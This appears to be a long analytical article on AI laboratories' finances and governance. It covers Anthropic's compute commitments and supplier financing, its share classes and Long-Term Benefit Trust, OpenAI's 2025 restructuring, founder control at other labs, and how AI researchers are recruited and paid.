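Broadcom has the most complicated position. It leases equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend Anthropic money for the rent, and now owns shares in it. According to capefearadvisors, Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion borrowed to buy one large batch of Google's chips for Anthropic's use. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could at the same time lose rent, have to pay the lenders and see its Anthropic shares lose value.

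### Shares without votes

*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft each as an investor in Anthropic, a supplier, a sales channel for its models and a competitor. A laboratory has reason not to let competitors vote on its directors, so Anthropic uses non-voting Class N shares. An unaffiliated buyer of these shares generally receives ordinary voting shares, so the restriction does little to reduce the value of Class N shares.

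Non-voting shares also suit the suppliers, because American law requires companies to notify the government before they buy large amounts of another company's voting shares, but generally not before they buy non-voting ones. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's shares and Google 13.4%, not counting a small dilution from the extra shares the banks bought. Agreements with Anthropic cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, and the caps may count shares differently from these percentages.

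A supplier without a vote can still have influence through its contracts, which set the conditions for further investment and the consequences of unpaid rent. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

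The cloud companies had obtained large stakes and, in some cases, a share of the laboratories' revenue. Some agreements gave them a right to be consulted, possible influence through board seats, or exclusive or preferential treatment. The laboratories had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. FTC staff called this "circular spending" and thought cloud companies might use it to limit their losses, as in the example above.

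The staff also worried that changing suppliers would be costly for laboratories, and that cloud companies could use confidential information about a laboratory's finances, models and customers to improve their competing products. They did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. They combined or anonymised many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which laboratory accepted which term. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by one other commissioner, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He became the agency's chairman a few days later.

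The staff's confidential evidence only goes up to September 2024, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft replaced that exclusivity with a right of first refusal in January 2025, and gave up that right in October. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have since agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory is now less likely to depend on one backer, but a few companies have a stake in several competing laboratories.

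Spending commitments have grown greatly over the same period. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. The roughly $13 billion that Amazon has paid for its stake in Anthropic can cover only a small part of that.

### How much Anthropic has committed to spend

Anthropic's first public prospectus, in October 2026, left the total for its compute commitments blank, and journalists gave different figures. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion, which counts future leases of compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion by counting compute commitments of every kind, including cloud contracts that require minimum spending.

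*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists the main commitments. At the end of June, Anthropic had committed to about $265.6 billion of purchases and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion. The three sums total $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure, but they partly overlap, so the total is only a rough guide. The $417 billion is more than the value of the leases signed by the end of June, so it probably includes some signed later.

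On 2 November, Anthropic put its compute commitments, a figure it had previously left blank, at $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030.

Some of these commitments are much harder to cancel than others. Anthropic can leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers. By contrast, from early 2027 either side can cancel Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. SpaceX is not among Anthropic's disclosed investors, and its AI models compete with Claude. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1,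 by the numbers*, found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion total value of seven large contracts.

Other contracts may never take effect. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reports that $213.8 billion of the November total could be terminated or depended on conditions, such as the supplier's ability to raise money. The analyst Nick Patience gives two examples. Anthropic can end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a building. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale, another smaller cloud company, depends on financing that Nscale had not yet found.

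### Inflated demand or ordinary vendor finance

Critics say that when suppliers fund their customers' purchases, demand looks stronger than it is. The supplier reports rising revenue, the laboratory reports a rising valuation, and investors in both may be counting the same dollars twice. Critics often cite the telephone boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent billions of dollars to young telephone companies, which used the money to buy their equipment. Many of the borrowers failed after 2000, and the lenders lost those customers as well as the money they had lent.

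Defenders answer that this is ordinary vendor finance, in which a seller helps a customer to pay, as makers of cars and aircraft routinely do. They also say that computing capacity for AI is scarce, so a supplier with more buyers than chips does not need to invent demand, and a laboratory must reserve capacity years ahead or go without.

Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. It was trying to sell shares at the time, so a survey of customers is better evidence. Patience cites one from November 2026, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits came with the plans customers had chosen, so the survey probably overstates the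 physical shortage of compute, but its results would be hard to explain if the demand were invented.

Comparing the labs' costs with their revenue is another way to check the charge of circular financing. According to Zinner, compute cost Anthropic roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025, so investors, including suppliers, were covering much of the bill. A year later compute took 55% of revenue, and customers were covering it. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than two and a half times its revenue. Circular financing therefore explains a good deal of what OpenAI spent in 2025 but much less of what Anthropic spent in 2026. Anthropic's revenue still depends partly on its suppliers, because it makes nearly half its sales through cloud companies, some of which also buy its models for their own products.

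Loans from outsiders are less independent as evidence of demand when a supplier guarantees them. Epoch AI, a research group, identified nearly $50 billion of debt funding Anthropic's building programme, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Broadcom's guarantee covers more than half of that sum, so many of the lenders were relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's.

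Outsiders also struggle to trace the money. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found eighteen financial or commercial ties. Both sides named each other in only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion.

These deals have tied Anthropic to its suppliers less than the FTC's staff feared. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips and sells those models through all three of the largest cloud companies. But it has to pay each of those companies a minimum for years, whatever happens to prices or technology. Suppliers can also come to depend on laboratories. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of contracted business it had yet to deliver.

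The greater danger for Anthropic is a fall in sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use, many of whom can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic had committed to about $265.6 billion of its own, excluding leases. It told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these obligations, and that it expects its growth to slow. Dario Amodei's public forecasts of demand for AI therefore also bear on whether his company can pay its bills.

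## Who holds the votes and appoints the directors

A list of a laboratory's owners is a poor guide to who controls it. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no say in choosing its directors, while Mark Zuckerberg can choose Meta's entire board although he owns about 13% of the company. It is more useful to ask who appoints the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, who can change the rules, and who can sue if the laboratory abandons its mission.

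Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate body to protect its mission. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial business. The other laboratories in the table have no such body.

| Laboratory | Who appoints directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can change the rules | Who can sue over the mission |
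|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust (four of seven) and the founders (three) | The board | The board and the founders; founders and employees together can override the Trust | Shareholders |
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The board, which the Foundation can replace | The company, after notifying the attorneys general | Attorneys general; large shareholders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg, with the board | Nobody: it has no legally binding mission |
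| xAI | Musk, through his votes in SpaceX | The board, which Musk can replace | Musk, with the board | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google's chief executive | Alphabet | Nobody |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Reportedly Murati | Reportedly only Murati | Reportedly Murati | Large shareholders |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Liang | Liang | Nobody |

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus separates the right to profits from the right to vote.

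| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the founders (a single share) | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
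| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Suppose the founders oppose a shareholder proposal and there are 100 possible votes. The Class F share would count for 50.1 votes against it. Even if every Class A shareholder voted in favour, the proposal would get 49.9 votes and fail. Selling more Class A shares to the public wouldn't change this, because it would only divide the same 49.9 votes among more people.

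The founders' lead is larger than this because they also own Class A shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. At the offering price, the company had about 18 billion shares. Even if all of those were Class A, the founders would own about 9% of them, which adds between four and five votes to their 50.1. Everyone else therefore has at most about 45 votes, and in practice fewer, because many of the 18 billion are non-voting Class N shares. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under proxies they cannot revoke, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

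Even if they all voted together, public shareholders would lose any contested election for the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, as well as votes on shareholder proposals and other general business. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Delaware law does give a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would harm that class in particular, so Class A holders could sometimes block a charter change, but they could not pass one on their own.

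Class A holders could win a vote if a majority of the founders could not agree on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes would then generally be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders backed a proposal by 70% to 30%, the Class F votes would split the same way and the proposal would pass.

The Class F share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors outside the Trust's control. But as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so a new majority shareholder could replace only some directors each year.

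These seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has also called a co-founder, is not among them. The company told Dina that it is "still fair" to describe him as a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law gives too little weight to people outside the company. Customers, staff and suppliers can bargain for better terms or leave, but the general public has no contract with an AI laboratory and could still suffer if its technology caused a catastrophe. Even in a public benefit corporation, shareholders alone normally elect and remove the directors. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to be accountable to people who own no shares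 in the company.

The Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and four votes are enough to dismiss the chief executive. In principle, the trustees could install a board that would remove Dario Amodei, but they would need to fill all four seats first. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that one of those seats had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, resigned in May. The Trust's remaining appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They held three of the six occupied seats. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably be a conflict, but a three-to-three tie would still not remove him.

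Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a more powerful Trust that can stop company decisions. A narrower power is better documented. Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trustees can then try to prevent the step through the directors they appoint.

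Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who served one-year terms and elected their own successors. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) includes an interview with Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who called this arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing them might help preserve the mission or might compromise the trustees' independence.

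The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organisation, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Both had left by spring 2024. By October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. That seems fair. The lack of safety expertise matters most in a dispute over whether a model is safe to release, because the trustees would have to rely on other people's technical judgement.

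### How founders and employees could override the Trust

The 2023 design included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grew as the Trust gained the right to appoint more directors.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers, defended this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They presented the Trust as a modest experiment and argued that shareholders needed protection in case the trustees acted badly. Their argument has some force, because few investors would put billions of dollars into a company if five strangers could wreck it and nobody could overrule them. But the lawyers had helped design the arrangement for a paying client, so their approval is no substitute for an independent assessment.

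The monitoring site AI Lab Watch disagreed in its post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, arguing that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. Anthropic had not published who held the votes or the size of the supermajorities needed to override the trustees, so outsiders could not tell whether an override would be nearly impossible or fairly easy.

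The site later obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the Trust's powers through the charter required a shareholder vote and the consent of at least 75% of the directors, which meant four of the five on the board at the time. Once the Trust had appointed three of the five, at least two of its own appointees would have had to agree to weaken it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry in the partly automated database Longterm Wiki, lists two ways the shareholder vote could pass until November 2025: with 75% of the eligible votes, or with a combination of majorities among the founders and the preferred shareholders.

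Besides the charter, the Trust had its own agreement, which Anthropic kept private. In October 2026 loops found no provision in the latest charter that let other shareholders override the trustees, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the private agreement. Three weeks later Anthropic filed the agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus. The critics had been asking for it for three years, but Anthropic published it more because of the rules for public offerings than because of their requests.

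The listing also changed who can override the Trust. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can do so if the employees join them. Employees take part through Class E shares, which Popular AI says give them a vote on specified protections. Founders cannot hold these shares, and employees who leave for a rival lose them. So the power to override the trustees, which in 2023 belonged to a coalition of shareholders that could include outside investors, now belongs mainly to Anthropic's founders and employees.

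This protects the Trust from Amazon, or from a fund that wants higher profits. It does less to protect the trustees from the executives they are supposed to check. Employees might refuse to help the founders weaken the Trust, particularly those who joined because of the company's mission. But they also own shares whose value depends on Anthropic's success, and the founders have much influence over their careers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the staff took his side. The protection from the employees' vote also depends on how large a majority of them the founders need.

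### Who can sue Anthropic

Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to sue a private company's directors over the balance between profit and public benefit must together own at least 2% of its shares. At Anthropic's valuation of May 2026, that stake was worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Going public therefore gave many more people the right to bring such a case, including safety campaigners who could pool enough shares with wealthy supporters. The case would still be hard to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

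A different rule covers the trustees. According to Morley and his co-authors, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. AI Lab Watch at first worried that this was a back door for investors. An outside adviser then told the site that the arrangement was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke their own rules. Under either rule, members of the public cannot go to court to complain that the Trust has been too timid.

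### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the commercial company but no longer control it. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could also object. They are their states' chief legal officers and can go to court to protect a charity's assets. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

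When OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, the Foundation received 26% of the commercial company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, as OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general confirms. This power comes from special voting rights, so the Foundation keeps it no matter how much new share sales dilute its stake.

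The attorneys general attached conditions that require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety or security. Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against other interests, even on safety, so OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures, and Stokel-Walker reports that it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

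Nearly the same people sit on both boards, which weakens the Foundation's oversight of the commercial company. At the time of the restructuring, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was also a director of the company. Altman sat on both boards. The company's board can dismiss him, and the Foundation can replace that board if it fails to act, but most of the Foundation's directors would then be judging their own decisions as company directors.

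Delaware's attorney general required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the commercial board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee. He attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote, so he can hear what the executives tell it. Two independent directors can ask awkward questions and make a disagreement harder to hide, but they cannot outvote the rest.

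Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, considers the settlement better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She told Stokel-Walker that, for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also cautioned that outsiders cannot easily tell how well OpenAI is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

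Other critics argue that the nonprofit received too little for giving up its claim on profits above the old cap. If OpenAI became as valuable as its leaders hoped, that claim could have been worth far more than a quarter of the company. OpenAI's defenders reply that the cap was so high that the claim might never have paid anything, and that investors would not have supplied enough money to reach the cap while it remained in place. Both sides' estimates rest on guesses about OpenAI's future profits. The exchange was clearly worst for the nonprofit if AI made a few companies extraordinarily rich, which was the case the cap existed to cover.

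The attorneys general can sue OpenAI over its charitable duties and the agreed conditions. Shareholders with at least 2% of the commercial company can sue over how it balances profit and public benefit, as at Anthropic before its listing. The Foundation is one of these shareholders, but it would be suing directors it had appointed.

The settlement may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made it harder to go public at a good price. The same article describes a paper that rates Anthropic's model above OpenAI's, although a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could at that time have ended the Trust. That ranking is hard to accept without reservation, because the Foundation can appoint the whole board and is backed by two state governments, while the Trust's main advantage is that its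 members are much further from the company's business.

### Founders who control their companies outright

Zuckerberg controls Meta through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. If Meta had 100 shares, and he owned 13 with ten votes each while other people owned 87 with one vote each, he would have 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%. Webull, a brokerage, estimates that his actual share of the votes is also about 60%. He is both chairman and chief executive. The board can legally dismiss him, but he could then elect a new board to reinstate him.

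Musk has a similar arrangement at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Filings with the American communications regulator before the two companies merged showed that he held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later. In the same period, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The episode shows that a public benefit purpose does little to constrain a company when one person can remove it without outside approval.

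Defenders of founder control argue that it lets a company make expensive long-term investments without worrying about the next quarter's results. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class of shares beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed similar stocks by 2.4 points. But investors are most willing to accept weak voting rights when a company already looks exceptional, so founder control may not have caused the higher returns. Shareholder returns also don't measure how a company treats everyone else.

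A founder who controls the votes can spend heavily on safety against investors' wishes, but can also cut that spending. At Meta and SpaceX, no trustee or nonprofit can object. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, but they must override or win over the Trust to control a majority of the board seats.

Some newer laboratories give one founder even more formal power. According to press reports in 2025, Murati's vote on the board of Thinking Machines Lab outweighs those of all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 times the normal votes, and the team has let her cast them. If that is right, neither the directors nor the investors can remove her without her consent. The company is a public benefit corporation, but because it is private, only shareholders with 2% or more could sue over its purpose. Safe Superintelligence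 is also private and does not have to publish its voting rules, although many people expect unusual safeguards there because of its name and its founder's reputation. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11% of Mistral in 2025 and got a seat on an advisory strategic committee, which gives it access to Mistral's leaders but no control over them.

Chinese company records from early 2025 showed that Liang held about 84% of DeepSeek, directly and through other firms, so he could appoint its directors and change its rules without anyone else's consent. His main constraint is the state, which requires companies to complete a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public. Officials can therefore delay a product without owning any shares, a power that few American regulators had over a frontier model in 2026. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, these officials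 pursue political censorship as well as safety.

### DeepMind's failed bid for autonomy

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission inside Google. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, but it never publicly named the members.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had failed. DeepMind had asked for a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because its founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google kept full ownership, and a review council of mostly senior Google executives was to oversee DeepMind's work.

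DeepMind's founders had trouble getting the structure they wanted because they had already sold the company to Google. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and had no legal duty to give up an asset it had paid for. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, wrote an early version of the Trust into their first investment documents in 2021, when investors could still decline to invest.

Google DeepMind now has no board of its own that could resist Alphabet. Its head reports to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's directors. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half of Alphabet's votes through special shares, so outside investors would have little chance of outvoting them, even together. If Pichai ordered the release of a model that the laboratory's leaders considered dangerous, they could argue, resign or go to the press, but they would have no right to refuse. Defenders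 of this arrangement can point out that Alphabet has reasons to be careful, since Google has more to lose from a disaster than a young company does and enough income to delay a release.

### Whether a mission body has changed a major decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop a laboratory is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. The paper asks each laboratory to name the person who holds the power and to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge.

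OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, but investors and staff reversed the decision within days. A more lasting change came in May 2025, when OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, largely because of the attorneys general and outside critics. The nonprofit's own board had proposed the plan, even though it was responsible for protecting the mission and that control was its main means of doing so.

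The Foundation's safety committee has the clearest written authority to block a model. In OpenAI's normal process, an internal group assesses the risks, and then Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee would have to overrule that decision, probably under commercial pressure and at short notice. Authority is less clear at Anthropic, where Frazier had not seen any explicit rule that executives must leave such decisions to the board, let alone to the Trust.

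Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. A Trust that worked as intended might therefore do very little in public for years. It might also have influence that outsiders could not see, if executives dropped a plan because they expected the directors to object. A lack of public clashes is therefore weak evidence that the trustees are powerless, and Anthropic cannot cite it as evidence that they are effective.

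Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, closes with a commentary from the Trust. If the trustees used that commentary to describe a specific objection they had raised and what Anthropic did differently as a result, outsiders would learn more about the Trust's power than they can from the share classes.

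## How researchers are recruited, paid and kept

Besides the directors and trustees, who hold formal power over a laboratory, its researchers have informal power because they can resign and take what they know to a competitor. A few hundred people can do this on terms almost unknown in other industries.

### Why a few hundred people cost so much

Training a frontier model involves many decisions that nobody can fully work out in advance, such as how large to make the model, how to mix the training data, and what to do when an expensive run becomes unstable. Researchers call these decisions a recipe. Published papers leave out much of the recipe, so people learn it mainly by running very large experiments and watching some of them fail. Only a company with thousands of chips can offer that experience.

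In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on AI pay, a recruiter estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of making a model. A human resources manager at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recalled that the company's 2024 list of researchers to recruit had a few hundred names. The recruiter's estimate needs some caution because recruiters benefit when employers believe talent is scarce, but the ByteDance figure comes from an employer and is similar.

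OpenAI's accounts give an idea of what such a person might be worth. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026) reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, probably for training models. A researcher who got the same results with 1% less of that compute would save about $106 million a year. A saving of that size makes a nine-figure offer easier to understand, although nobody can know before hiring someone that they will achieve it, and a colleague might have found the same improvement a month later.

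Ning Mingliang (2026), a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that employers also bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. On this view, the premium is for scarce know-how, so it should fall as that know-how spreads. Know-how does seem to spread when people change employers. 智能涌现 credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with much of the groundwork for ByteDance's successful video model Seedance. Such stories cover hires that worked, and without a public record of the expensive ones that failed, they don't show how often such hires succeed.

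Scarcity can also give researchers a say in what their employer does. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt that was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What an offer contains

Equity often makes up more of a researcher's pay than salary does. A company may grant it as shares or as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Someone with an option to buy at $100 gains $150 if the share reaches $250, and nothing if it falls to $90.

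Employees gain ownership of their equity gradually through vesting, which typically takes four years. Many companies add a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests, so someone who leaves before it ends gets no shares.

Suppose a researcher joins a company worth $100 billion, with a billion shares worth $100 each. She receives 40,000 shares, worth $4 million, which vest over four years with a one-year cliff. Within months, the company has issued 200 million new shares and its valuation has tripled to $300 billion. Each share is now worth $250, so her grant is worth $10 million, which is two and a half times its original value rather than three times because of dilution. If the price stays at $250, how much of that she keeps depends on when she leaves.

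| Leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | Nothing | $10 million |
| 18 months | $3.75 million | $6.25 million |
| 36 months | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 48 months | $10 million | Nothing |

After the first year, each extra month earns her about $208,000 in shares, compared with the $83,000 she expected when she signed. A rival who wants to hire her after 18 months has to offer $6.25 million just to replace the shares she would lose. A rising valuation therefore helps a laboratory keep its staff without paying them more cash. When the valuation falls, staff are harder to keep, because their old grants lose value and a competitor can offer new ones at today's lower price.

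In late 2025, OpenAI stopped making new employees wait six months before any of their equity vested, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*. Employees now have less financial reason to stay through their first months. The change also makes an offer safer for recruits who worry about losing the job within six months, which presumably matters more when several companies are bidding for them.

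Headline valuations can mislead employees about their own gains. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) used the valuation before investors added money in February. The $965 billion valuation Anthropic announced in May included the money from a new round. These two figures suggest that the company's value nearly tripled in under four months. But the valuation rose from $380 billion after February's round to $900 billion before May's, so each share became worth about 2.4 times as much.

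### Selling shares before a company goes public

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because the company usually has to approve any sale. A tender offer is an organised sale in which employees sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. In August, OpenAI used its own money to buy almost $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at its March valuation of $852 billion (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*, a Russian news report).

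These sales make equity more attractive to recruits, who can see that earlier employees were able to turn theirs into cash. They also make it easier to resign, since someone who has already made several million dollars no longer needs to stay until more shares vest. But employees who sell early can miss out on later gains. Anthropic's staff would have missed most of the later gain on any shares they sold at February's price.

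In a tender offer, the company decides who may sell, how much and when. This gives it some power over former employees, and OpenAI at one time made their ability to sell depend on their silence. A stock market listing largely removes this power, although employees of newly listed companies often have to wait some months before they can sell freely.

### Compute, publication and mission

Researchers also bargain over working conditions. Zuckerberg said in a July 2025 interview that the people he was recruiting asked for as few subordinates and as many chips as possible. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a lower salary with more chips may be the better offer. But a promise of chips is rarely as legally binding as a share grant, and an executive can reassign the chips a few months later.

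Outsiders can judge researchers only by work they can see, so a laboratory that lets its staff publish helps them build a reputation and helps rivals find them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI and made internal approval harder to get. Chinese laboratories that release their models often publish detailed reports with long lists of authors. 智能涌现 describes a former Zhipu researcher, Cheng Ye'an, whose name appeared on the report for Moonshot's K3 model after he changed companies. He specialised in training models to write software as agents, which had been one of Zhipu's strengths.

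Some people will accept less money to work somewhere whose purpose they believe in. Dario Amodei relied on this in 2025, when he said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals because that would be unfair to colleagues at the same level. A year later he warned his staff that a growing number of people were joining for the money, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. By then Anthropic's shares had risen so much that people who cared only about the mission and people who cared only about money would both have accepted a job there, so nobody could easily tell them apart.

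### What the laboratories pay

The best evidence comes from documents that companies must file. Anthropic's updated prospectus records $1.7 billion of employee compensation expenses in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), which is nearly $1.3 million a year. The monthly figure matches a calculation based on the 5,300 people employed at the end of the quarter. The company was growing fast, so its average headcount during the quarter was lower and the true cost per person somewhat higher.

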